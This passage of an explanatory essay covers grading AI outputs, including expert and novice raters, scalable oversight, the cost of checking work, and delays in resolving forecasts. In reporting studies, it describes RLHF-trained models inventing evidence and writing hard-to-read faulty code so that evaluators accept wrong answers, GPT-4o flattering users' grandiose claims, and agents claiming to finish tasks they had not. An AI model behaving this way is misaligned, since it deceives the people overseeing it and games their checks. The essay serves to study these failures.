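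Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracy beside its Diamond scores, but those figures come from the full set. Diamond can't provide a fair human baseline because its makers chose the questions based on how well people had answered them.

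GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The benchmark is now of little use to developers for comparing models, but the human result still matters because a non-expert who grades a current model's chemistry answers probably knows far less chemistry than the model does.

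### When trained and general readers prefer different texts

Creative writing has no answer key, so the gap can only be measured through agreement. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from leading US creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public to compare short passages that imitated well-known authors. In each pair, a trained writer had written one passage and an AI model the other, and readers didn't know which was which. Some AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others came from a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the imitated author's complete works.

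| AI passage | Readers | Chose the AI passage for quality | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Trained | 27% | 0.41 |
| Instructions and examples | General | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 70% | 0.12 |

(The first two percentages are worked out from the study's odds ratios.)

The general readers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08), but their votes leaned towards the AI passages. A reward model trained on thousands of such votes would average out much of the noise and keep that preference, so it would favour writing that the trained readers had rejected by almost three to one.

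Fine-tuning cut the difference between the groups from 30 points to 12, and both groups then favoured the same side. The task and the kinds of reader were the same, so the size of the gap depended on which answers people were comparing. A developer who measures the gap once, before training, can't assume it will be the same for the answers the policy writes later.

The general readers were not necessarily wrong. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons people gave in what appears to be the same experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. The experts may have noticed more, but they had also attended similar programmes and written the human passages themselves (though nobody judged their own), so some of their agreement could come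 from shared schooling. Whether to train on the experts' verdicts depends on who the writing is for.

### Sandwiching: can novices supervise with help?

Paying experts to grade everything is expensive, and for some future tasks no human may be expert enough. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed using the expert–novice gap to test ways around these problems. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than the novices but less capable than the experts, so it is "sandwiched" between them. The novices then try to get the model to do the task well without help or data from the experts, who check the result only at the end. If a method works, the novices' supervision should come close to what the experts would have provided.

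Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple experiment in which novices answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so on those questions they were novices only because they lacked time.

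| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Novice with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the assistant closed 55% of the gap between novices and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. That is impressive for such a basic method, though the experimental setup favoured it in several ways. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. They also excluded the best unassisted performer from both groups of five, because neither was really a novice. The MMLU expert figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

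The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant's help, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four participants' pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the assistant sounded sure and the participants couldn't check the claims.

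A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the general problem has a good solution, since people have faced it for centuries. A business owner who knows nothing about contracts has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't fully know what the owner wants, and the contract is usually worse than one an owner with legal training would write. The comparison is fair, but the owner still does better with a lawyer than without one. For training, the practical question is whether assisted novices judge well enough to keep a policy from exploiting them. Bowman and colleagues didn't test this, because their assistant wasn't trained on the participants' verdicts.

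### Learning to convince

A policy trained on novices' verdicts can learn to make errors that novices miss. Suppose novices approve 60% of correct medical answers, 30% of clumsy wrong ones and 70% of persuasive wrong ones. Before training, half the policy's answers are correct, 45% are wrong and clumsy, and 5% are wrong and persuasive. The novices then approve 60% of the correct answers and only 34% of the wrong ones, so they look like usable graders. But persuasive wrong answers get the highest average reward. If the policy can produce them at will, training will make them more common, and the novices' verdicts will become less accurate even though they judge each kind of answer as they did before.

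Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually given through a reward model. The team trained one small model to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that people had written in a pilot study.

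The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students who knew Python ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more often and made more errors in all three cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
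| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the decline wasn't due to less effort. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill, so the experiment doesn't show how much expertise would have helped.

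For a while this was the standard evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* gives good reason to doubt that the RLHF was ordinary. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll went through the code and found that the training setup cut each story to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of its usual length. They estimate that this made 86–88% of questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story. A policy trained this way can't learn to be right and can't lose reward for being wrong, so it can only learn to sound right.

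They reran the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story again in the newer setup, accuracy stayed near chance, but the overoptimization seen with the original setup didn't return, so missing information can't fully explain it. They didn't repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. They also didn't test a corrected version of the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the prompts.

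The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers cut long inputs, and that hiding the story simulates real graders who have no time to check a long source. The second point is partly convincing, since graders often lack the means to check. But the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either choice. People in its experiments still accepted more wrong answers after the model had this kind of training, though the experiments didn't test how often a well-built training run would have the same effect.

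The same doubt applies to work that relies on the experiment. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses it to argue that a policy can shift abruptly from honest answers to a persuasive style. The figures it cites, a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness, come from the one setting that the critics reran with the opposite result.

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Users are often novices in the subject they ask about, and they may reward agreement as well as false expertise. Lambert gives an example of the resulting behaviour, known as sycophancy. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed grandiose claims, including one user's apparent claim to be God.

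### Finding the experts without an answer key

So far the experts have been people with the right degree or with more time. Credentials are a rough guide, and in some fields even well-qualified people disagree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites the psychologist James Shanteau's finding that agreement among experts varies widely between fields. It lists correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and reports 0.60 for estimates of a publication's yearly advertising pages. These figures apply to particular questions rather than whole professions, and the physicians who applied the HealthBench criteria agreed much less than the medical figure would suggest.

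Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a way to identify experts from their judgements alone. An expert should give different scores to different cases and similar scores to the same case seen twice. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) ratio combines the two:

CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeats

For numerical scores, discrimination is the mean square between cases and inconsistency is the mean square between repeats, so their ratio is the F-ratio from an analysis of variance. Suppose three judges each score three medical answers twice on a ten-point scale.

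| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 9, 7 | 8, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Middling answer | 6, 4 | 3, 7 | 4, 6 |
| Worst answer | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 9 |
| CWS ratio | 9 | 0.25 | 9 |

Judge A's average scores for the three answers are 8, 5 and 2, so the mean square between answers is 18. A's repeat ratings of each answer differ by two points, so the mean square within answers is 2 and A's CWS ratio is 18/2 = 9. With two ratings per answer, a judge's intraclass correlation with themselves is (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1), which gives A a reliability of 0.8. Judge B's scores vary more between repeats than between answers.

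Judge C also scores 9, despite ranking the answers backwards. The ratio's main weakness is that any consistent rule can get a high ratio, even a wrong one. A program that scored answers by their length would always give the same answer the same score, so its inconsistency would be zero and its ratio infinite.

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested how well the CWS ratio tracks skill on two tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. Rankings by CWS and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, even though the golf ratio was calculated only from how far the ball rolled, without any information about the target. Both samples were small, but the ratio clearly reflected some differences in skill.

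Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average response was simpler and worked better, giving correlations with accuracy of 0.70 and 0.89. Consensus theory develops this idea by estimating each rater's competence from their agreement with the others and giving better raters more weight. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applies it to readings of elbow X-rays.

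Three raters are enough to show how this can work. Let m be twice the agreement rate between two raters, minus one. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the accuracy of the first rater is

a₁ = (1 + √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)) / 2

If raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% and 2 and 3 agree 56%, the three values of m are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The formula then gives accuracies of 90% for rater 1, 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3. It doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but it assumes that the raters are better than chance.

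Comparing judges with the consensus exposes a single mistaken judge, whose scores differ from everyone else's. It fails when most judges make the same mistake. On every GPQA Diamond question, most non-experts chose a wrong option. If they had tended to choose the same one, this method would have rated the chemists as the least competent members of a panel of two chemists and ten non-chemists.

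## The cost of checking compared with the cost of producing

Even an expert who recognises every right answer is of limited use as a grader if recognising one takes as long as producing it. The cost ratio measures this:

cost ratio = cost of checking an answer / cost of producing one

The ratio of the work of checking to the work of producing varies across the examples in Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial, so the ratio is far below one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so the ratio is near one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, so the ratio can be above one.

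### Whose time, and how many errors

The ratio of checking to production, in time or money, depends on who does each. In *GDPval*, experts reported taking 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and OpenAI's software logged an average of 109 minutes for an expert to assess a model's version, a ratio of 0.27. But GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes for about $0.76, while the expert's review cost $86 in wages. The review therefore took about 24 times as long as the model's work and cost about 113 times as much.

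Checking can also cost more than producing when machines do both jobs. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write misleading news articles and a fact-checking agent investigate them using web search. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing, and the agent still could not settle some claims without an expert or private data.

The time needed for a check also depends on what share of errors the checker must catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, catching 90% of errors takes 11.5 minutes and catching 99% takes 23. For a task that takes 46 minutes by hand, the ratio of checking time to production time is therefore 0.25 when the checker must catch 90% of errors and 0.5 when the checker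 must catch 99%.

Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine financial figures, one of them wrong. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' accounts, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped most, as the model predicts, although in this test nine lookups were enough to check everything. The percentages are rough because each lookup limit was tested on only 25 flawed briefs.

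The cost of checking also depends on how many checks share the same preparation. If an answer key or test suite costs F to write and serves N checks, each check costs F/N plus the cost of running it. Suppose a program takes an hour to write by hand, and a good test suite for it takes ten hours to write but almost nothing to run. The ratio of checking cost to production cost is 10 for a single attempt, 1.25 if a policy tries the task eight times, and 0.01 if it tries a thousand times. A developer who writes tests by hand therefore has good reason to reuse each task.

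The producer can sometimes do this preparation with less effort than the checker. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about research papers. An author has to lay out an argument clearly only once, but if it is unclear, every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct it. If an extra hour of the author's time saves each of 50 readers ten minutes, the readers save more than eight hours in total. Similarly, a client can send back a program that is hard to follow and ask for one with tests.

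Without automated checking, the time people spend checking tends to grow with the size of the work. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that a person has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output unless tests or proofs let a machine do it. Under that assumption, a task twice as long takes twice as long to check, so the ratio of checking time to production time stays the same. Checking time also depends on the exact claim. Confirming a reported security flaw may take minutes, but confirming that a program has no flaws means examining all of it.

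### The break-even rule for delegated work

Suppose a person can do a task in h minutes or check somebody else's attempt in v minutes. The attempt itself is free and succeeds with probability p, the check is always right, and the person redoes any failure from scratch. Delegating then takes v + (1 − p)h minutes on average. This is less than h when

p > v/h

so the break-even success rate equals the cost ratio. If checking takes 100 minutes and doing the task takes 400, delegation pays when more than 25% of attempts succeed. At a success rate of 40%, the average is 340 minutes, a saving of an hour. At 20% it is 420 minutes, so the person would have done better to start alone. Even a flawless assistant leaves 100 minutes of checking, which limits the speed-up to a factor of four.

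GDPval applies this formula to its own averages, adding the short time the model takes. It counts an attempt as a success if an expert prefers the model's work to a human professional's. The last two columns show speed relative to an expert working alone.

| Model | Success rate | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
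| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even rate is about 27%, and GPT-4o is the only model below it. These figures are calculated from average times; nobody timed experts working this way. Retrying until the model succeeds has the same break-even rate as delegating. If checking an attempt takes v minutes, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the expert would take h minutes to do the task unaided, then each success requires v/p minutes of checking on average, which is less than h exactly when p exceeds v/h. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model always fails certain tasks, an expert who keeps retrying them will never finish.

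The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic work, they would redo at most about 18% of tasks, and the formula would give a GPT-5 speed-up of 2.2 instead of 1.12.

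All four models are now old. As success rates rise, the break-even threshold matters less and review time matters more. Lijo calculates that an expert who reviewed every deliverable could work at most 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5, even if all of them were perfect. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excluded review time.

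An expert could stop reviewing a model's answers once it had proved reliable, but showing that it is reliable also takes a lot of checking. The expert would need to check about 300 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%.

### When the checker misses errors

Real checkers miss things. Let s be the share of wrong answers the checker catches, and let c be the eventual cost, in minutes, of each one that slips through. Delegation now costs v + (1 − p)(s·h + (1 − s)·c), and it pays when

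p > 1 − (h − v) / (s·h + (1 − s)·c)

A perfect checker has s = 1, which gives v/h again. For a checker who catches 80% of errors, with v and h still at 100 and 400 minutes, the break-even rate depends on the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a missed error (minutes) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 400 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 73% |

In the first row, careless checking appears to save time because the person doesn't redo work that they wrongly accepted. A worker who never hears about the errors might delegate to an assistant that succeeds 10% of the time, but a client who loses 2,000 minutes to each error should want a success rate of at least 58%.

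Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict between workers and employers in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker decides how much to delegate to AI and how hard to check, but the employer may value success and failure differently. For a given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight change in the worker's ability to spot errors can therefore cause them to switch abruptly from one to the other. Some workers who make the best choice for themselves become less valuable to the employer than they were without AI.

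A checker can also reject correct answers. If it rejects a share f of them but catches every error, delegation is worthwhile when p(1 − f) > v/h. With f at 10%, the break-even rate in the example rises from 25% to about 28%. These rejections waste time, but they don't cause wrong answers to reach the client.

Often nobody knows how much harm a missed error does. Lijo therefore calculates how much time an error would have to waste to cancel out the tool's benefit, by dividing the time saved per task by the additional errors per task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, while those without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. The model saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 errors per task, so it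 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, and most clients would probably lose more than that.

How many errors a checker catches also depends on how much they trust the producer. In another part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the AI reviewer's prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups than it did when the prompt gave the true rate, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so the skipped lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief but added an average of 135 minutes for missed errors.

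### Training depends on the absolute cost

The cost ratio helps in deciding whether to delegate a task, but it doesn't measure whether a developer can afford to train on it. Checking a 900-digit sum takes about as much work as computing it, yet a computer does it almost instantly. Expert review in GDPval costs much less than producing the work, but it would be far too expensive as a training signal.

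A modest training run of 150 batches, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, produces 76,800 answers to grade. If each check takes one second, grading takes about 21 hours of computing, and many checks can run at once. If each check takes an expert 100 minutes, grading takes 128,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 64 people. At the wage of about $47 an hour that GDPval's figures imply, this would cost about $6 million.

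Hiring more experts would shorten the run, but only up to a point. If each batch must be graded before the policy can generate the next, even 512 experts, one for every answer in a batch, would need 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour days, to grade all 150 batches.

Making the model cheaper to run would barely increase the amount of reviewed work a budget can buy. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to make discoveries, shows that when checking costs far more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much one can check. At GDPval's prices, $10,000 buys about 115 pieces of GPT-5's work with an expert review of each. Free generation would raise that to 116, while halving the cost of review would raise it to 228.

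*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how long careful human labelling took. The labels were for testing AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone, such as editing a file or finding a fact on a website. Six graduate students labelled 1,128 recordings of agents at work, with three students judging each one, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The team kept 1,019 recordings. The labelling took roughly 800 hours, including a second look at the hardest cases, or about 47 minutes for each recording kept.

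At that rate, labelling 76,800 answers would take about 60,000 hours. A developer could use one reader per recording and accept noisier labels. If all 800 hours had gone on the first three readings, each reading would have averaged 14 minutes, and labelling the answers for the training run with one reader would still take about 18,000 hours.

AI judges are far cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge all 1,019 recordings and GPT-5.5 cost $45. At those rates, 76,800 verdicts would cost about $7,500 with Opus or $3,400 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues consider frontier models too expensive for training runs that need millions of verdicts. A million would cost roughly $98,000 or $44,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a large AI company. They instead collected nearly 100,000 examples on which strong judges agreed and trained smaller judges on them. The smaller judges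 cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the frontier models, and the cost of labelling is spread over every verdict they give.

### Does the cost grow with the delay?

So far, the cost of checking has meant the work that goes into it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a broader definition that includes the wait for the truth. Their formula is

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

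where t is the feedback latency, meaning the time until the truth about an outcome emerges, S is the expert's stock of experience, and w(S) is the wage that such experience commands. A task counts as verifiable if this cost falls below a budget B. The paper contrasts a compiler error, which shows up in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail.

Experience reduces the cost of verification by letting experts anticipate how things will turn out, but it also raises their wages. Suppose an expert with S = 1 charges $100 an hour and the latency is two hours, so verification costs $200. With an expert who has twice the experience, verification would cost $100 at the same wage, but $300 at $300 an hour.

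The formula also makes cost proportional to latency, which is hard to defend as a measure of labour. For the forecast about whether a bill will become law within six months, or about 4,380 hours, the formula gives a verification cost of $219,000 at $50 an hour and S = 1. But somebody can look up the result in a few seconds and grade a thousand such forecasts on the same day. A quick check can also be expensive, since a crash test gives its result in a fraction of a second but destroys a car. Proportionality makes sense only when somebody works throughout the wait, as GDPval's reviewers did.

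Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that active checking may take little time. They interpret latency as the period during which an error can go undetected while the verifier remains liable for it. This is reasonable for an investor with money at stake. However, liability depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it does, and the expert's wage is a poor guide to either. The formula gives two forecasts that resolve on the same day the same cost, even if one settles a bet between friends and the other guides a billion-dollar investment.

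A more plausible formula would treat work and waiting separately:

cost = wage × hours of active checking + chance of error × damage per month × months undetected

Even here, the second term is proportional to the delay only if damage builds up at a steady rate. The original formula also substitutes experience for waiting but doesn't account for experts' prediction errors. The original formula may still rank tasks roughly correctly, since long waits often come with large liabilities. But a developer setting a grading budget needs separate figures for hours of work and resolution time.

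### The generation–verification gap

Researchers use a similar-sounding term, the generation–verification gap, for the difference between how accurately a model checks answers and how accurately it produces them, regardless of the expense. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to research on human memory, where people often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one.

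*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well models produce and check solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems. Three models wrote solutions and then judged each step of their own work, and human annotators labelled the same steps. The models' verdicts matched the annotators' labels more often than the steps were correct, and the reverse was true for only a few problems.

Comparing a model's verification rate with its solve rate favours verification. A model that marks every step correct has a verification rate equal to its solve rate, so the gap is zero. If only 30% of its steps are correct and it marks every step wrong, it scores 70% as a verifier and appears to have a 40-point gap, even though it can't tell a good step from a bad one. Measuring error rates separately for correct and incorrect steps would avoid this problem.

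Models aren't always better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier study that found no gap between the two when Qwen-2 answered factual questions, and another that documented cases where models generated better than they verified. When a model doesn't know a fact, reading a proposed answer may not help it much, so checking can be no more accurate than producing an answer, even though a one-word verdict takes much less compute.

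### Cheap checks can be wrong

The AI judges in OSReward cost much less than human graders but made many mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.7% of the recordings overall and on 69.7% of a harder subset. About 70% of the runs in that subset were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about as well. Among judges that cost less than $3 to run on the full set, the best was right on 57.0% of the harder subset.

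Most of the judges' mistakes favoured the agent. The judges relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, and often accepted unfinished work when the agent claimed to have completed the task. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, caught only 1.5% of the failures in the hard subset. In training, such a high false-positive rate would reward a policy for claiming success whether or not it had done the work. The cost ratio does not reflect these errors, since a checker that accepts every answer without looking has a ratio of zero.

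## How long the truth takes to arrive, and how often it arrives at all

A developer can grade the forecast about a bill once the legislature votes or the six months run out. Other questions are never resolved because a clinical trial stops early, an agency drops the statistic that a forecast referred to, or nobody repeats an experiment. A developer who wants to grade answers against actual outcomes needs to know how long those outcomes take to become known and how often they become known at all.

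A resolution curve shows both. It gives R(t), the share of all questions that resolve within time t of being asked:

R(t) = π × G(t)

Here π is the share that will ever resolve, and G(t) is the share of those that resolve within time t. If π is below 1, the curve levels off below 100%.

In two invented tasks, predicting court rulings and diagnosing machine breakdowns, half of the questions that ever resolve do so within six months, and half of the rest resolve in each six months after that. Courts eventually rule in 95% of the cases, and the parties settle the others. Engineers eventually check only 40% of the diagnoses, because owners scrap most broken machines without opening them.

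| Time since asking | Rulings known | Diagnoses confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47.5% | 20% |
| 12 months | 71% | 30% |
| 24 months | 89% | 37.5% |
| Eventually | 95% | 40% |

Resolved questions took a median of six months for both tasks. But after two years, a developer who asks 1,000 questions of each kind will have 891 graded predictions and only 375 graded diagnoses. Those 375 may also be unrepresentative, since owners are more likely to open up expensive machines.

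### Questions that are still open

When this curve is estimated from real records, some questions will still be open, often because they are recent. Statisticians call these observations censored. We know only that a question open for two months has a resolution time longer than two months. Counting open questions as failures makes the curve too low, while dropping them makes questions look quicker and more certain to resolve than they are.

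The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each question for as long as anyone has watched it. At each time tᵢ when questions resolve, let nᵢ be the number still open and under observation, and dᵢ the number that resolve. The estimated share still open at time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t

Suppose a team has asked 100 questions on various dates, and 40 have resolved.

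| Month | Open and observed | Resolve | Share that stays open | Estimated share resolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80/100 | 20% |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 45/60 | 40% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 15/20 | 55% |

Between months one and three, 20 open questions leave the count because the team asked them less than three months ago. Another 25 leave before month six because they are less than six months old. The estimated share of questions resolved by month six is 55%, although only 40 of the 100 have resolved so far. Half of those 40 took a month, but the estimate for all questions doesn't pass 50% until month six.

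The method assumes that recent questions will resolve at the same pace as older ones did at the same age, which fails if the team has started asking harder questions. Treating annulled questions as censored is also a mistake, because it assumes they would have resolved like the rest, when they never will.

A Kaplan–Meier curve stops at the age of the oldest question, so it can't show directly how many will never resolve. For that, statisticians use a "cure" model, named after patients who are cured and never relapse:

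S(t) = (1 − π) + π × S₀(t)

where S₀(t) is the share still open among questions that will eventually resolve. This is the resolution curve turned upside down, since S(t) = 1 − R(t). Estimating π takes long follow-up. In the first table, 47.5% of rulings are known after six months, and that figure alone would fit a task that later reaches 95% as well as one that stops at 50%.

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, make the same split between whether and when using prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that are worth $1 each if something occurs before a set date and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.60 implies a chance of about 60%. A week before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by that date cost $0.20 and the one for a strike by December 31 cost $0.75. Traders therefore put the chance of a strike by the end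 of the year at 75%, and the chance that it would come within the week, if it came by then, at 0.20/0.75, or 27%. Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. Developers who pick questions because they expect an early answer probably can't rely much on the expected date.

### The bias from counting only resolved questions

Suppose a developer asks 100 questions of the form "Will X happen within 100 days?", and 30 of the events occur, at evenly spread times. A question can be settled as Yes on the day its event occurs, but it can't be settled as No before day 100. By day 50, the developer has 15 settled questions, all of them Yes, and 85 open ones. Using only the settled questions, the developer would estimate that the events happen 100% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. The estimate would still be 100% on day 99, because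 all 70 Nos are settled on day 100.

This can reverse a comparison between forecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On day 50, a forecaster who gives every question 90% has an average score of 0.01, and one who correctly gives every question 30% has 0.49. After day 100, the averages are 0.57 and 0.21. The developer can avoid this by waiting until a batch's last deadline to score any of its questions, including those that resolved early.

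In real records, too, the delay can depend on the answer. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a cancer drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while the company runs a longer trial to confirm that patients benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still undecided. Full approval took a median of 3.10 years and withdrawal 3.83 years, so an early count would overstate the share of successes. Strong results also arrived sooner than weak ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that full approval took a median of 2.15 years when the trial showed that patients lived longer and 3.70 years when it didn't.

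Among the 133 decided cases, 23% ended in withdrawal. The final share for all 167 could be as low as 19%, if every open case receives full approval, or as high as 39%, if none does. Reporting this range avoids guessing about the open cases.

### An event, its publication and its acceptance

"Resolved" can mean that an event has occurred, that a source has published it, or that whoever is responsible has accepted the answer. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome and others can dispute it during a short challenge period. A first dispute usually restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) says that such a vote takes 48 to 96 hours. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, measured the steps on the blockchain. Without a dispute, settlement came a median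 of 84 to 598 seconds after the challenge period ended, depending on the contract version. After a second dispute, settlement took about three to four days.

Those are delays in acceptance, which are easy to confuse with the wait for the event. On newer contracts, the median time from the request for an answer to the first proposed answer was two to nine days, but this often includes waiting for the event, because the platform often creates the request along with the market, long before the event happens. Nechepurenko had no record of when a source published the answer for any of the 185,550 questions in the data. The rules can also change while a question is open. Market creators issued clarifications on 1,350 questions, usually after the request for an answer but before anyone proposed one.

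Fan and colleagues wanted to find when the public could first have known about each of 256 turning points in geopolitical conflicts. They had an AI agent search the web twice per event for the earliest report that met the market's rules, and a third search decided between conflicting answers. They dropped 48 events, nearly a fifth, because the times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market. This left 208 events with a reliable publication time.

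In mathematics, the gap between publication and acceptance can last for years. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of the solutions were already years old. For these, anyone measuring resolution time from the website would have used the date the proof was rediscovered instead of the date it was published.

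### Resolved shares in different fields

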